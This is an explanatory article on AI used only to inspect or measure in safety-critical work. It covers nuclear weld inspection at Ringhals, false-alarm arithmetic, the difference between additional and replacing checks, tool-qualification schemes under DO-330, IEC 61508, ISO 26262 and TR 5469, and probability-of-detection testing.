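# AI used only to measure, monitor or check in safety-critical work, and how its results come to shape decisions

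## What it means for AI to measure without deciding

In many safety-critical jobs, people use AI only to inspect, monitor or check something. In these measurement-only uses, the AI reports a property of the thing, and a person or a separate rule fixed beforehand determines what to do about it. For example, software marks suspicious areas on a screening image, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back.

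Nuclear plants supply a well-documented case. The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 openings, or penetrations, for the metal tubes that let operators control the reaction. Heat and pressure can crack the tubes and their welds. While the reactor is shut down for maintenance, technicians move an ultrasonic probe over each penetration and record the echoes, and an analyst checks the record for signs of a crack. *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), published in the Electric Power Research Institute's *EPRI Journal*, reports that one lid yields about four miles of data, of which the part that deserves a closer look may be a quarter of an inch. Analysts work in shifts around the clock. PNNL, a US national laboratory that does research for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes flaws at the Shearon Harris and Palisades plants that examiners missed even though they were in the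 recorded data. Investigators listed long working hours among the causes.

On 3 June 2025 the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, meaning one whose method an independent body had tested and approved. The system, developed by EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw, screens the data and highlights possible defects. Human experts then look at those places and "make the final decisions", according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing.

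### From measurement to action

In 2000, the researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work people do with machines into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can do all or part of any stage, and how much it does at one stage does not determine how much it does at the next. For example, a computer may diagnose a patient on its own while a doctor chooses the treatment.

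At Ringhals the probe and its recorder acquire the information. The AI and the analyst both analyse it. The AI marks stretches of the record, and the analyst judges whether an echo there comes from a crack or from the harmless geometry of a weld. Someone then selects an action, such as accepting the part, repairing it or scanning it again, and a crew carries it out. Measurement-only use keeps the AI inside the first two stages, acquiring and analysing information. The third stage, selecting an action, can be automatic. A gas alarm that closes a valve at a set concentration acts without a person, and the use still counts as measurement-only if people chose that concentration separately from the instrument that supplies the reading.

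Analysing information is hard to separate from selecting an action, a distinction that matters in experiments on failing automation. Even acquiring data involves choices. *Deep learning in automated ultrasonic NDE* (2021), a review of AI for nondestructive evaluation, covers neural networks that remove noise from the signal before anyone reads it, and warns that they can lose information from weak echoes, which the analyst then cannot judge. Flags make the distinction even less clear. A mark on the record describes the metal, but it also directs the analyst's attention, and choosing where a person looks is close to selecting an action. Richard Jacob, a physicist quoted in PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026), said that with a screening tool under evaluation there, inspectors could "focus only on the relevant data", which means that the AI determines which data are relevant.

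The four stages describe the work but poorly predict how people will behave in it. Jamieson and Skraaning, agreeing with an earlier critic, caution that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

### Flags, misses and false alarms

An AI that reports a crack in a weld as about 4 millimetres long is measuring. Comparing that length with a 3-millimetre limit is verification, which means checking whether a product, result or action meets a stated requirement. The limit is part of a decision rule, fixed in advance, that separates passing results from failing ones. Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which means checking whether a thing is fit for its purpose. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes this distinction in the same terms. A weld can meet the 3-millimetre limit and still break in service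 because somebody chose the wrong limit, and measuring more accurately will not reveal that mistake.

A flag is a mark the tool puts on an item to show that it may be defective or dangerous. A miss is a real defect or danger that the tool, or a person, fails to report, and a false alarm is a flag on something sound or safe. Sensitivity is the share of real defects that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it leaves unflagged. Designers have to plan for both misses and false alarms, since the National Academies expect that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. These systems do best on common cases and worse on rare ones, such as flaws in weld inspection. They can also pick up accidental cues. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

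In a hypothetical lot of 10,000 welds, 100 are flawed. An AI with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% flags 95 of the 100 flawed welds and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags are right, about a third, although both rates look excellent. There are so many sound welds that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the flawed welds do. The share of correct flags therefore depends on how many welds in the lot are flawed, as well as on the AI. If only 10 of the 10,000 welds had flaws and the AI's two rates stayed the same, fewer than one flag in twenty would be right.

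In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) ran scans of mock-up pipe welds through a commercial tool made by Trueflaw. The tool found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 flaws in all, and 44% of its flags were correct. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* reports that a later version found every flaw but raised more false alarms. The 44% can't be assumed to hold in a working plant, where most welds are sound, because the mock-ups were made to contain flaws.

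Elen and colleagues did not report specificity because they thought counting correctly unflagged regions was a poor fit for this kind of tool. A continuous scan has no natural number of defect-free regions to count. The invented example avoids this problem by counting whole welds.

A tool's false-alarm rate depends on which flags count as false, so a low published rate may reflect a narrow definition. In a technical brief of October 2022, EPRI described a field trial at a US plant and classed only about 13% of the flags as false, meaning that noise had set them off. About another 56% came from the weld interface or from mechanical marks on the tube. EPRI thought the tool was right to raise these, since an inspector has to judge such echoes. If a false alarm is any flag on sound metal, many of these are false alarms too.

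### Adding a check or replacing one

A tool with the same error rates can make an inspection safer or less safe, depending on what happens to the other checks. In *Comparative accuracy*, Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) sorted new medical tests by role: a test can replace an existing one, come before it as triage, or add to it. They argued that sensitivity and specificity alone cannot show whether a test suits its role, and that researchers should compare the whole testing pathway with and without the new test.

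In safety work, an AI is an additional check if people add it while keeping every earlier check. It is a replacing check if people use it to justify dropping or reducing another check. Triage means using the AI's result to choose which items people examine, in what order, or how closely. If triage changes only the order, people still examine every item. If they don't examine unflagged items, the AI has become a replacing check for those items, whatever it is called in the procedure.

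In the weld example, inspectors could still read all 10,000 scans, and a flag from either the AI or an inspector could be enough to hold a weld back. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a paper on how to report studies of diagnostic tests, calls this an "OR" rule. An inspector would still read the scans of the five flaws that the AI misses, and the AI could only add detections, provided the inspectors read as carefully as before. EPRI's brief describes a case where such a second reading would have helped. At one US plant, inspectors had missed or misread cracks in several successive examinations. EPRI later ran the data through its tool, which flagged 13% of the data, including every flawed region.

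If the inspectors open only the 293 flagged scans and reject a weld when they agree with the flag, the AI's five misses are final. This is an "AND" rule, because both the AI and the inspectors must find the flaw. However skilled the inspectors are, the inspection as a whole cannot find more than 95% of the flaws. EPRI likewise concluded that under a procedure showing inspectors only the regions its own tool flagged, they could not find what the tool missed, so the AI itself would have to flag every flawed region in the qualification test.

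The tool is attractive because it saves labour. In the field trial it flagged 463 feet of data out of 4.4 miles, and EPRI's *Nuclear Technology Transfer Awards* (2025) credits it with cutting the review workload by up to 95%. That saving is possible only if analysts no longer read all the data. The field trial was purely an additional check, since EPRI's team worked in parallel with the plant's regular inspectors and neither group influenced the other.

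Ringhals went further. Its owner, Vattenfall, intended from the start that the AI would screen all the data before analysts saw it. In the blind part of the qualification, the AI had to flag every known flaw before the examiners could begin, and the examiners then had access to the whole dataset. During the first of two outages, the analysts did not trust the tool and reviewed all the data themselves. EPRI Journal reports that within several days they were confident it missed nothing, and that the plant relied on it from the beginning of the second outage. The developers freeze the model after qualification, so it always gives the same output for the same data, but its role still changed from something close to an additional check to something close to a replacement. EPRI Journal does not report how much unflagged data the analysts still opened at the second outage.

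The blind test is better evidence for that change than the days of agreement. Flaws are rare, so a short run of rechecking will seldom find one. If five flaws remained among the 9,707 unflagged welds in the weld example, inspectors who reread a random 1,000 of those welds would find none about 60% of the time, even if they missed nothing in those 1,000.

### When influence is a fault

A measurement is worth having only if at least one of its possible results would lead to a different action. An inspector who would accept every weld regardless of the scan doesn't need the scan. In the example, a weld has a 1% chance of being flawed before the AI checks it, a 32% chance if the AI flags it, and about a 1 in 1,900 chance if it doesn't. Treating flagged and unflagged welds alike would mean ignoring the measurement. So the fact that an AI's result changes what people do doesn't count against using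 it.

An AI's influence becomes a problem when it bypasses the agreed decision rule or when nobody chose it. At one hypothetical plant, the written procedure requires analysts to read every scan in full, but at the end of a night shift they begin to skim whatever the AI has left unmarked. A second plant openly decides to skip unflagged scans, tests the arrangement and accepts the expected misses. Analysts at the two plants may end up reading the same amount of data, but the first plant's safety case is based on two full readings of each weld. One of those readings is now only partial, and the people responsible for the risk do not know it. Vattenfall's reliance on its tool is much closer to the second plant's, because the company declared the AI's role beforehand and a qualification body examined it.

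A plant can also follow every procedure without anyone there making an important choice. If a supplier adjusts the tool to keep the number of flags low, and the plant never asks how many flaws the tool then misses, no one at the plant has accepted the five misses.

Intended influence can still be dangerous, because managers may decide on weak evidence to let an AI check replace an existing one. Some unplanned influence does good, as when an analyst learns from the AI's flags to recognise a kind of echo they used to miss. The distinction between intended and unplanned influence is whether anyone could weigh the effect before relying on it.

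An AI tool that only measures can still influence decisions in ways nobody chose. Whoever sets the threshold at which the tool raises a flag determines how many flaws go unflagged, and so makes part of the decision. If people examine only the welds it flags, its result is final for all the others. A mark on a screen can also sway the person reading it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated result, or to miss what it did not report, despite other evidence. An organisation can get so used to acting on alerts that people stop doing the check meant to follow each one, even though the procedure still requires it. And if only flagged welds get a second look, the records that people later use to train or grade the tool will contain few of its misses, so it will seem better than it is.

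## How safety standards classify a tool that only checks

Engineers had to classify tools that only check long before they used AI for the job. Gas sensors, test programs and code checkers all report a result and leave the action to a person or another device. Under the main safety standards, a tool's rating depends much more on the harm a wrong result could lead to than on whether the tool decides anything. Users need little proof that a tool works if someone else will catch its errors, but much more if the faults it misses pass straight into the finished product.

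### Why a sensor belongs to the safety function

A safety function is meant to prevent or reduce a risk of harm. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines it as a function that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international report on AI, repeats this definition and lists smart sensors among the devices that can make up a safety system.

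The gas alarm that closes a valve at a set concentration shows why. Its sensor only measures, but the valve closes in time only if the sensor registers the gas, the logic compares the reading with the limit, and the valve moves. Suppose that the sensor fails on 1 in 50 of the occasions when the plant needs it, the logic on 1 in 10,000 and the valve on 1 in 200. (These figures are invented.) If the failures are independent, the chance that all three parts work is

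0.98 × 0.9999 × 0.995 ≈ 0.975

so the safety function fails about once in 40 times. Adding the three failure probabilities gives almost the same result, 0.0251, of which the sensor contributes 80%. Perfect logic would make no visible difference. Even with perfect logic and a perfect valve, the function would still fail once in 50 times.

According to the National Academies, engineers use such figures by setting a tolerable risk for the whole system and giving each part a share of the risk reduction, which may require better sensors or more of them. They often express the target as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. For functions that rarely have to act, IEC 61508 puts SIL 1 at between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, and SIL 2 at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. On this number alone, the invented alarm reaches SIL 1. To reach SIL 2 with the same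 logic and valve, the sensor would have to fail less than about once in 200 demands. Two independent sensors would also be enough if either could close the valve, since both would fail together only once in 2,500 demands.

Two copies of the same AI model would not help in this way, because they would miss the same things. Worn parts fail at random, but a frozen model that misreads a certain echo will misread it every time. Engineers call this a systematic failure, one that only a change to the design or the process can remove. A miss rate measured on test data therefore depends on how closely the test cases resemble the real ones, and engineers can't simply treat it as a hardware failure rate. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that using statistical methods to evaluate safety-related software is still controversial.

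### Tools that check aircraft software

An aircraft's software developers also use tools that never fly. DO-178C, the main guidance on airborne software, covers when they must show that a tool is dependable, a process called tool qualification. A companion document, DO-330, covers how. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification*, from a supplier of testing tools, gives three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A program that generates code is an example.
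- **Criterion 2:** the tool could only fail to detect an error, but developers use its result to justify dropping or reducing a different check, or a development step that could affect the software.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could only fail to detect an error, and developers claim nothing beyond what it checks. A program that compares source code with a coding standard is an example.

The criterion and the software's level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). Software levels run from A, where a failure would do the most harm, to D.

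| Criterion | Software level A | Software level B | Software level C | Software level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error and justifies dropping something else | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), TQL-1, the most demanding level, has 76 objectives, and TQL-5, where most tools fall, has 14. At TQL-5 the developer treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how it was built. For a trained model, the developer would then need no evidence about the training data, which is a reason for caution in applying the scheme to AI.

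Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains why a tool gets a stricter qualification level when developers use its results to justify dropping another check. DO-178C requires several checks in a row so that one can catch what another misses. A static analyser, for example, examines code without running it. If developers run fewer tests because of its results, they have removed a check based only on the analyser. For software at levels A and B, the analyser then needs TQL-4, which requires a description of everything the tool does, details of its architecture, and verification that it meets its own requirements. If the records for TQL-4 don't exist, developers can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but they may claim credit only for what it checked directly, so they must still run the tests they hoped to drop.

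The previous edition, DO-178B, put all these checking tools in one class. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer who qualified a checking tool under the old edition and now needs TQL-4 should qualify it again, even if the tool has not changed.

Developers don't have to qualify a tool if someone independently verifies its output. For a checking tool, the Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that this verification must include confirming the activity that the tool automates, reduces or eliminates. Reviewing the tool's findings would presumably not be enough, since they don't include the errors it missed.

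### Tool classes in industry and cars

IEC 61508 has a simpler scheme for the tools that developers use offline. In UL (2024), a training presentation from the safety testing company, class T1 covers tools that cannot affect the executable code, such as text editors. T2 covers tools for testing or verification, such as static analysers and programs that measure test coverage. Their errors can hide a defect but cannot create one. T3 covers tools whose output contributes to the executable code, such as compilers. T2 includes both tools that add a check and tools that replace one, so the class alone doesn't show whether anyone has dropped another check because of the tool.

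ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, takes the rest of the process into account when classifying a tool. Engineers first rate the tool's impact: TI1 if they can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Most tools are TI2, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. Engineers then rate their confidence that something will prevent or catch the tool's wrong output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the grades as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything less.

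The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1 and needs no qualification. A TI2 tool's level has the same number as its detection grade, so TD3 gives TCL3, and both TCL2 and TCL3 require qualification. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* applies the method to the company's own testing tool, Reactis. The company rated it TI2 in every use and generally TCL3, because in most uses at least one possible error had a detection grade of TD3.

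The rating depends on how the tool is used, so the same program can be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another. Engineers can argue for TD1 if they fully repeat the tool's check by other means, but they lose that argument if they stop repeating it. ISO 26262 is therefore more informative than the T classes about replacing checks, but its rating is reliable only if the later check is done well. At the hypothetical plant, for example, the documented rating would still be TD1 even though tired analysts skim whatever the AI leaves unmarked.

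### The scheme for AI

When ISO and IEC published TR 5469, their technical report on AI and functional safety, in 2024, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it. The report gives an example of a two-part classification scheme. The usage level describes the AI's role, and the technology class describes how far known methods can show that the AI is safe.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
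|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant electronic system, where AI can make automated decisions about the system's function |
| A2 | Part of such a system, but with no automated decision-making by AI, as in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, where the function developed with it can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only during development, where the function cannot make automated decisions |
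| C | Not part of a safety function, but able to affect one indirectly |
| D | Not part of a safety function, and unable to affect one because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

Level A2 is the closest to measurement-only use inside a safety system, and would include an AI that monitors the gas sensor's signal for drift. According to a note, the rating can change depending on whether the diagnostic is critical to keeping the system safe or one minor contributor among many, but the note doesn't specify the new rating. The AI contributes little if a plant tests its gas sensor by hand every month and uses the AI for warnings between tests. But if the plant switches to yearly tests because the AI reports no drift, a missed fault could leave a dead sensor in place for months.

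Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable, which roughly describes an additional check. The B levels are harder to apply to checking tools. An AI that reviews the code of an automatic shutdown system makes no decisions itself, but the shutdown function it helps to develop does, so the wording could support either B1 or B2.

Technology Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods to fill the gap. Class III covers AI for which no known methods fill the gap. Parts of the same product can fall into different classes. For example, the ordinary software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

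Developers can apply existing risk-reduction methods to Class I technology and to any technology at level D. For Class II at levels A1 to C, they need an "appropriate set of requirements", which they must assemble from existing standards and the techniques surveyed in TR 5469. For Class III at levels A1 to C, no adequate set was known in 2024. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in use. A company with a Class III model therefore has a strong reason to argue that its product belongs at level D.

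### A disputed rating

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, rated their own AI at level D. It would support operators who refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. Operators can then act before the gas becomes concentrated enough to burn. If the gas reaches that concentration, an emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically, using conventional logic that doesn't depend on the AI. The team tested the forecasts on data from an open-ended channel because it knew of no public dataset from inside a ship.

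The separation means a fault in the AI cannot stop the shutdown from working. But level C seems the better rating, because the AI's purpose is to help operators avoid needing the shutdown, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system.

How often a safety function is needed matters because every safety function sometimes fails. Suppose the hydrogen shutdown failed once in 40 demands, like the invented gas alarm. With two dangerous leaks a year, it would fail about once in 20 years. If operators relied on forecasts that understated the danger and let four leaks a year reach the limit, it would fail about once in 10 years, with no change to the shutdown itself. Accurate forecasts would make failures rarer. In both cases the AI indirectly influences safety, which level D is supposed to exclude.

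### Criticism and the successor to TR 5469

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes AI too narrowly, as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model to produce, for example, a prediction. This description does not fit NASA's experiments with adaptive flight control, in which a neural network helped generate the commands that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. Ladkin also objects that TR 5469 relies on the term "algorithm" without defining it.

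The objection about flight control matters less for inspection tools. A crack detector answers a question about a scan, much as TR 5469 describes. For such systems, Ladkin proposes that engineers find out which questions the system must answer and whether it answers them accurately, since a wrong answer can help cause an accident.

Flehmig and colleagues complain that TR 5469 leaves gaps without recommendations. One gap directly affects checking tools, because the table's entry for Class II technology is the same, an appropriate set of requirements, at every usage level from A1 to C. Aviation developers can look up how much more evidence TQL-4 needs than TQL-5, but TR 5469 has no comparable graded requirements. The usage levels are also written for electronic safety systems. An AI that reads weld scans for an inspector isn't part of such a system, even though the inspection reduces risk.

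ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, which contains only information. The new technical specification, TS 22440, will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* shows the project as a single working draft in May 2024. ISO and IEC have since divided it into parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain examples, and its project page shows that voting on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development.

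Part 1 will contain the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the scope of Part 1 includes AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. The equivalent line in TR 5469 mentions only design and development. If the final text keeps this wording, AI tools that check safety software will be explicitly in scope.

### One crack detector in three arrangements

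The AI in the weld example finds 95% of flawed welds and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. The table shows how its rating would change depending on how it is used. The aviation, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 tool schemes cover tools for developing software, so applying them to weld inspection is an analogy.

| | Additional check | Replacing check | Wired to a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Inspectors read every scan in full | Inspectors read only flagged scans | Fixed probes scan a pipe weld, and the plant stops if the reported crack exceeds 3 mm |
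| Aviation | No qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 in some cases | No longer a tool, so the rules for the product apply |
| IEC 61508 | T2 | T2 | Part of a safety function with a SIL |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 | TCL3 | No longer a tool, so the rules for the product apply |
| TR 5469 | C | No exact match; A2 is nearest | A1 |

An AI used as an additional check needs little evidence, because inspectors would still have a full chance to find whatever it missed. But Level D would be too lenient, since the AI's flags may affect how the inspectors read.

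When inspectors open only the scans the AI flags, nobody looks for the defects it misses. In aviation terms, automating the reading of the scans calls for TQL-5. If the plant also used the AI's results to justify dropping a different check, such as a dye test for surface cracks, the equivalent for the most critical software would be TQL-4. Level C of TR 5469 no longer fits, because keeping the risk acceptable now depends on the AI working correctly.

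Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, sorts AI by autonomy, according to whether it gives information, gives advice, has limited control or is fully autonomous. Highlighting anomalies counts as advice, so the crack detector would be at the same level whether inspectors read all the scans or only the flagged ones. Adelard does warn that even AI that only gives information contributes to operators' decisions, and that operators may find an omission much harder to notice than a false statement.

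When the AI is wired to the shutdown, it still only measures. People chose the 3-millimetre limit, and simple logic compares the reading with it. Level A1 is the more cautious choice because no person stands between the AI's reading and the shutdown, though a company might argue for A2 on the grounds that the AI itself decides nothing. If the system used the same logic as the gas alarm and a shutdown device as reliable as the alarm's valve, the safety function would fail on about 5.5% of demands, and the AI would cause roughly nine-tenths of those failures. The function could then meet SIL 1 at best, even if the 95% figure held up in the working plant.

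False alarms would also be a problem because each one would stop the plant, whereas an inspector can dismiss a wrong flag in minutes. If the AI scanned a sound weld every hour and each scan had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the plant would stop about once every two days. And if the trained network belonged in Class III, the plant could not use TR 5469 to justify it at A1 or A2, and would need a conventional sensor for the shutdown.

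## Showing how well an AI inspection tool measures

Before anyone relies on an inspection tool, engineers test it on specimens with known flaws and count what it finds. They estimate the chance of detection for each flaw size, because large flaws are easier to find than small ones. A single percentage, such as the 95% sensitivity of the crack detector in the weld example, is incomplete because the same detector would score higher on a batch with long cracks than on one with short cracks.

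### The probability-of-detection curve

The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. On a graph against size it normally makes an S-shaped curve, near zero for tiny flaws and near 100% for large ones. The standard reference is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). When a trial records only whether the inspection found each flaw, analysts usually fit a logistic formula:

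POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ ln a)))

Here a is the flaw size, ln is the natural logarithm, and β₀ and β₁ are the two numbers that best fit the hits and misses. A larger β₁ makes the curve steeper. Suppose a trial of the crack detector gave β₀ = −1.62 and β₁ = 4, with size in millimetres. (These figures are invented.)

| Crack length | POD |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 17% |
| 1.5 mm | 50% |
| 2.6 mm | 90% |
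| 3 mm | 94% |
| 4 mm | 98% |

Engineers call the size with a 90% chance of detection a90. At a POD of 0.9 the formula reduces to β₀ + β₁ ln a = ln 9, so

a90 = exp((ln 9 − β₀) / β₁) ≈ 2.6 mm

This is an estimate, and another set of cracks would have given a slightly different number. Engineers therefore also report a90/95. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the upper 95% confidence bound for a90. If engineers repeated the trial many times with fresh cracks, a bound calculated this way would be at or above the true a90 about 95% of the time. With few cracks in the trial, the bound is far above the estimate. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 60 flaws. If the detector's a90/95 were 3.4 mm, the trial would not have shown that it finds 3-millimetre cracks 90% of the time, even though the best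 estimate is that it does.

According to a damage-tolerance handbook published by AFGROW, a90/95 should not be read as the largest crack an inspection could miss, because working out the chance of missing a large crack also requires knowing how many cracks of each size the parts contain. The detector would find 57% of the cracks in a lot if half were 1 mm long and half were 4 mm, but 98% if all were 4 mm.

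Size is also only one of the things that make a flaw hard to see. Xia and colleagues simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks and had five inspectors examine the images twice. Differences between the cracks explained more of the variation in the results than differences between the inspectors did. Turning a very tight crack a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can change it from obvious to invisible. A curve based on size averages over such differences, so it is accurate only if the trial's mix of cracks resembles the real one.

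The logistic formula also assumes that detection approaches certainty as flaws get larger. A neural network that has never learned to recognise some type of flaw may miss even large examples of it. Under the *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* from ASTM, an international standards body, the results are acceptable only if the fitted model adequately represents the data.

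### Why 29 flaws

Testing a single flaw size takes fewer specimens than fitting a whole curve. In the aerospace test described in ASTM's *Data Points*, an inspector has 29 chances to find a crack of the required size and must succeed every time.

The number comes from a short calculation. If the chance of finding each crack is p, and the results are independent, the chance of finding all n cracks is p to the power n. For p = 0.9,

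0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

An inspector with a POD of 90% or less would therefore find all 29 cracks less than 5% of the time. With 28 cracks the chance could exceed 5%, so 29 is the smallest number that supports a POD of 90% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, finding 10 out of 10 flaws supports a POD of only 74%. Supporting a POD of 95% takes a perfect score on 59 flaws, and 99% takes 299.

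The test is hard even for good inspectors. One with a POD of 95% would pass only 23% of the time, and one with 99% would pass 75% of the time. ASTM describes a second round in which an inspector who missed one crack can still pass by finding all of 17 more, for a total of 45 out of 46. A fixed test with 46 cracks and one permitted miss would give 95% confidence. But an inspector with a POD of exactly 90% has about a 7% chance of passing in either the first or second round, so the two-round procedure gives about 93% confidence.

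The calculation assumes that every crack is equally hard to find and that each is an independent trial. ASTM therefore requires cracks of the same type and size. Independence needs particular care with AI. Running a frozen model on the same recording 29 times counts as one trial, because the output will be identical each time. Using 29 slightly altered copies of one crack is also not equivalent to using 29 different cracks.

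The rule also ignores false alarms. A tool that flagged everything would pass, so a trial needs sound specimens as well as flawed ones.

### Nuclear ultrasonic inspection

ENIQ, a network of inspection specialists that publishes methods for qualifying inspections, gave European nuclear plants specific guidance in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021). The guidance considers four uses of a model: screening the data independently of the analysts, alerting analysts who still read everything, limiting their reading to flagged areas, and replacing them altogether. It concludes that all four require qualification, including the first, because even a supposedly independent screening might influence the analysts.

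EPRI is less strict and tells plants that, after training, they can use its tool as a backup without qualification. That is reasonable if the regular analysts finish before they see the AI's flags, but ENIQ's objection applies if they see the flags earlier.

Engineers can justify a conventional inspection procedure largely through physics. They test a few flaws that reflect sound poorly, then argue that the procedure will also detect easier flaws. ENIQ expects the case for a trained model to depend more on experiments, because physical reasoning explains less of what the model does. It recommends a single blind trial, for which the developers know neither the data nor the model's results in advance. The trial can include flaws smaller than the inspection has to find, to show how much margin the model has.

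For the Ringhals inspection, the developers trained the model on data from cancelled or decommissioned components, with virtual flaws added. The test used mock-ups that EPRI shipped from the United States because the plant had none. The model flagged every known flaw, and, according to EPRI Journal, every human candidate then passed with its help. Neither result can be converted into a probability of detection (POD), since EPRI Journal doesn't report how many flaws or candidates there were, and no comparison group took the test without AI.

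EPRI reports that the review took about four hours instead of four days at one US plant. In *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, Czeszumska (2025) outlines a similar sequence for an initial US qualification. Once the model had flagged every flawed region, a human candidate would review the flagged areas, and the usual limits on misses and false alarms would apply.

For welds between different metals, the evidence is weaker. Elen and colleagues reported a 92.5% detection rate for the Trueflaw tool, but the 95% bounds on that rate ran from 81% to 99%, so the trial did not show a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. The later version that Elen tested found all the flaws but gave more false alarms, so it may have become better at recognising cracks or just more likely to flag anything. A perfect score on 40 similar, independent flaws would support a probability of detection of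 about 93% with the same confidence, but these flaws varied in size, and a few were machined notches instead of cracks.

In the United States, AI qualification was still under discussion in 2026. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists talks in January on an AI qualification protocol and on the NRC's view of AI in inspections. In June, PNNL was still evaluating a screening tool for the NRC. According to EPRI Journal, regulators support uses that keep analysts involved, but analysis without human review would need much more evidence and changes to the rules.

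### Aircraft engines

A cracked turbine disc can burst with enough force to break through the engine casing. Engineers calculate how long a crack missed by one inspection would take to grow to a dangerous size, and schedule the next inspection before then. If a trial underestimates a90/95, they may leave too long between inspections.

AI can mark possible damage in X-ray images of engine parts, or in video from a borescope, a thin camera that technicians feed into the engine. An inspector then measures the damage and compares it with the limits in the engine manual. A convincing test set needs many separately damaged parts, because 100 video frames of the same nicked blade count as only one example of damage. It also needs a record of each flaw's size so that testers can check whether the AI finds damage near the limit, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

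Xia and colleagues note that manufacturing even a few hundred flaws for such a test set is expensive, and that engineers often have to make new specimens if the alloy changes. The two main users of the statistics in US aerospace have dealt with the expense differently. According to AFGROW, NASA has tested vendors on a fixed crack size, while the Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve because it is more useful.

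ASTM (2021) is a guide to qualifying software that helps inspectors recognise defects in X-ray images. It treats a false alarm as less serious than a miss that lets a bad part into service. It covers only deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and only if their code and parameters stay fixed after qualification. A neural network could meet both conditions, but only if it stops learning before it is qualified. ASNT's *AI Adoption Can Strengthen NDT Engineering Discipline* mentions a proposed broader standard on AI and machine learning in nondestructive testing.

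### Injectable medicines

Manufacturers of injectable medicines inspect every filled container for particles, cracks and faulty seals, by eye or with cameras. AI can help a camera system tell a glass particle from an air bubble. The machine often ejects rejected vials automatically, so people mainly set the rejection limits, investigate unusual reject rates and examine samples of accepted vials.

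Manufacturers commonly qualify a machine with a method developed by Julius Knapp. Human inspectors examine a mixed set of good and defective containers many times. The containers they reject at least 70% of the time make up the "reject zone", and the machine must reject these at least as reliably, on average, as the inspectors did. The method therefore doesn't penalize the machine for missing defects that people usually overlook.

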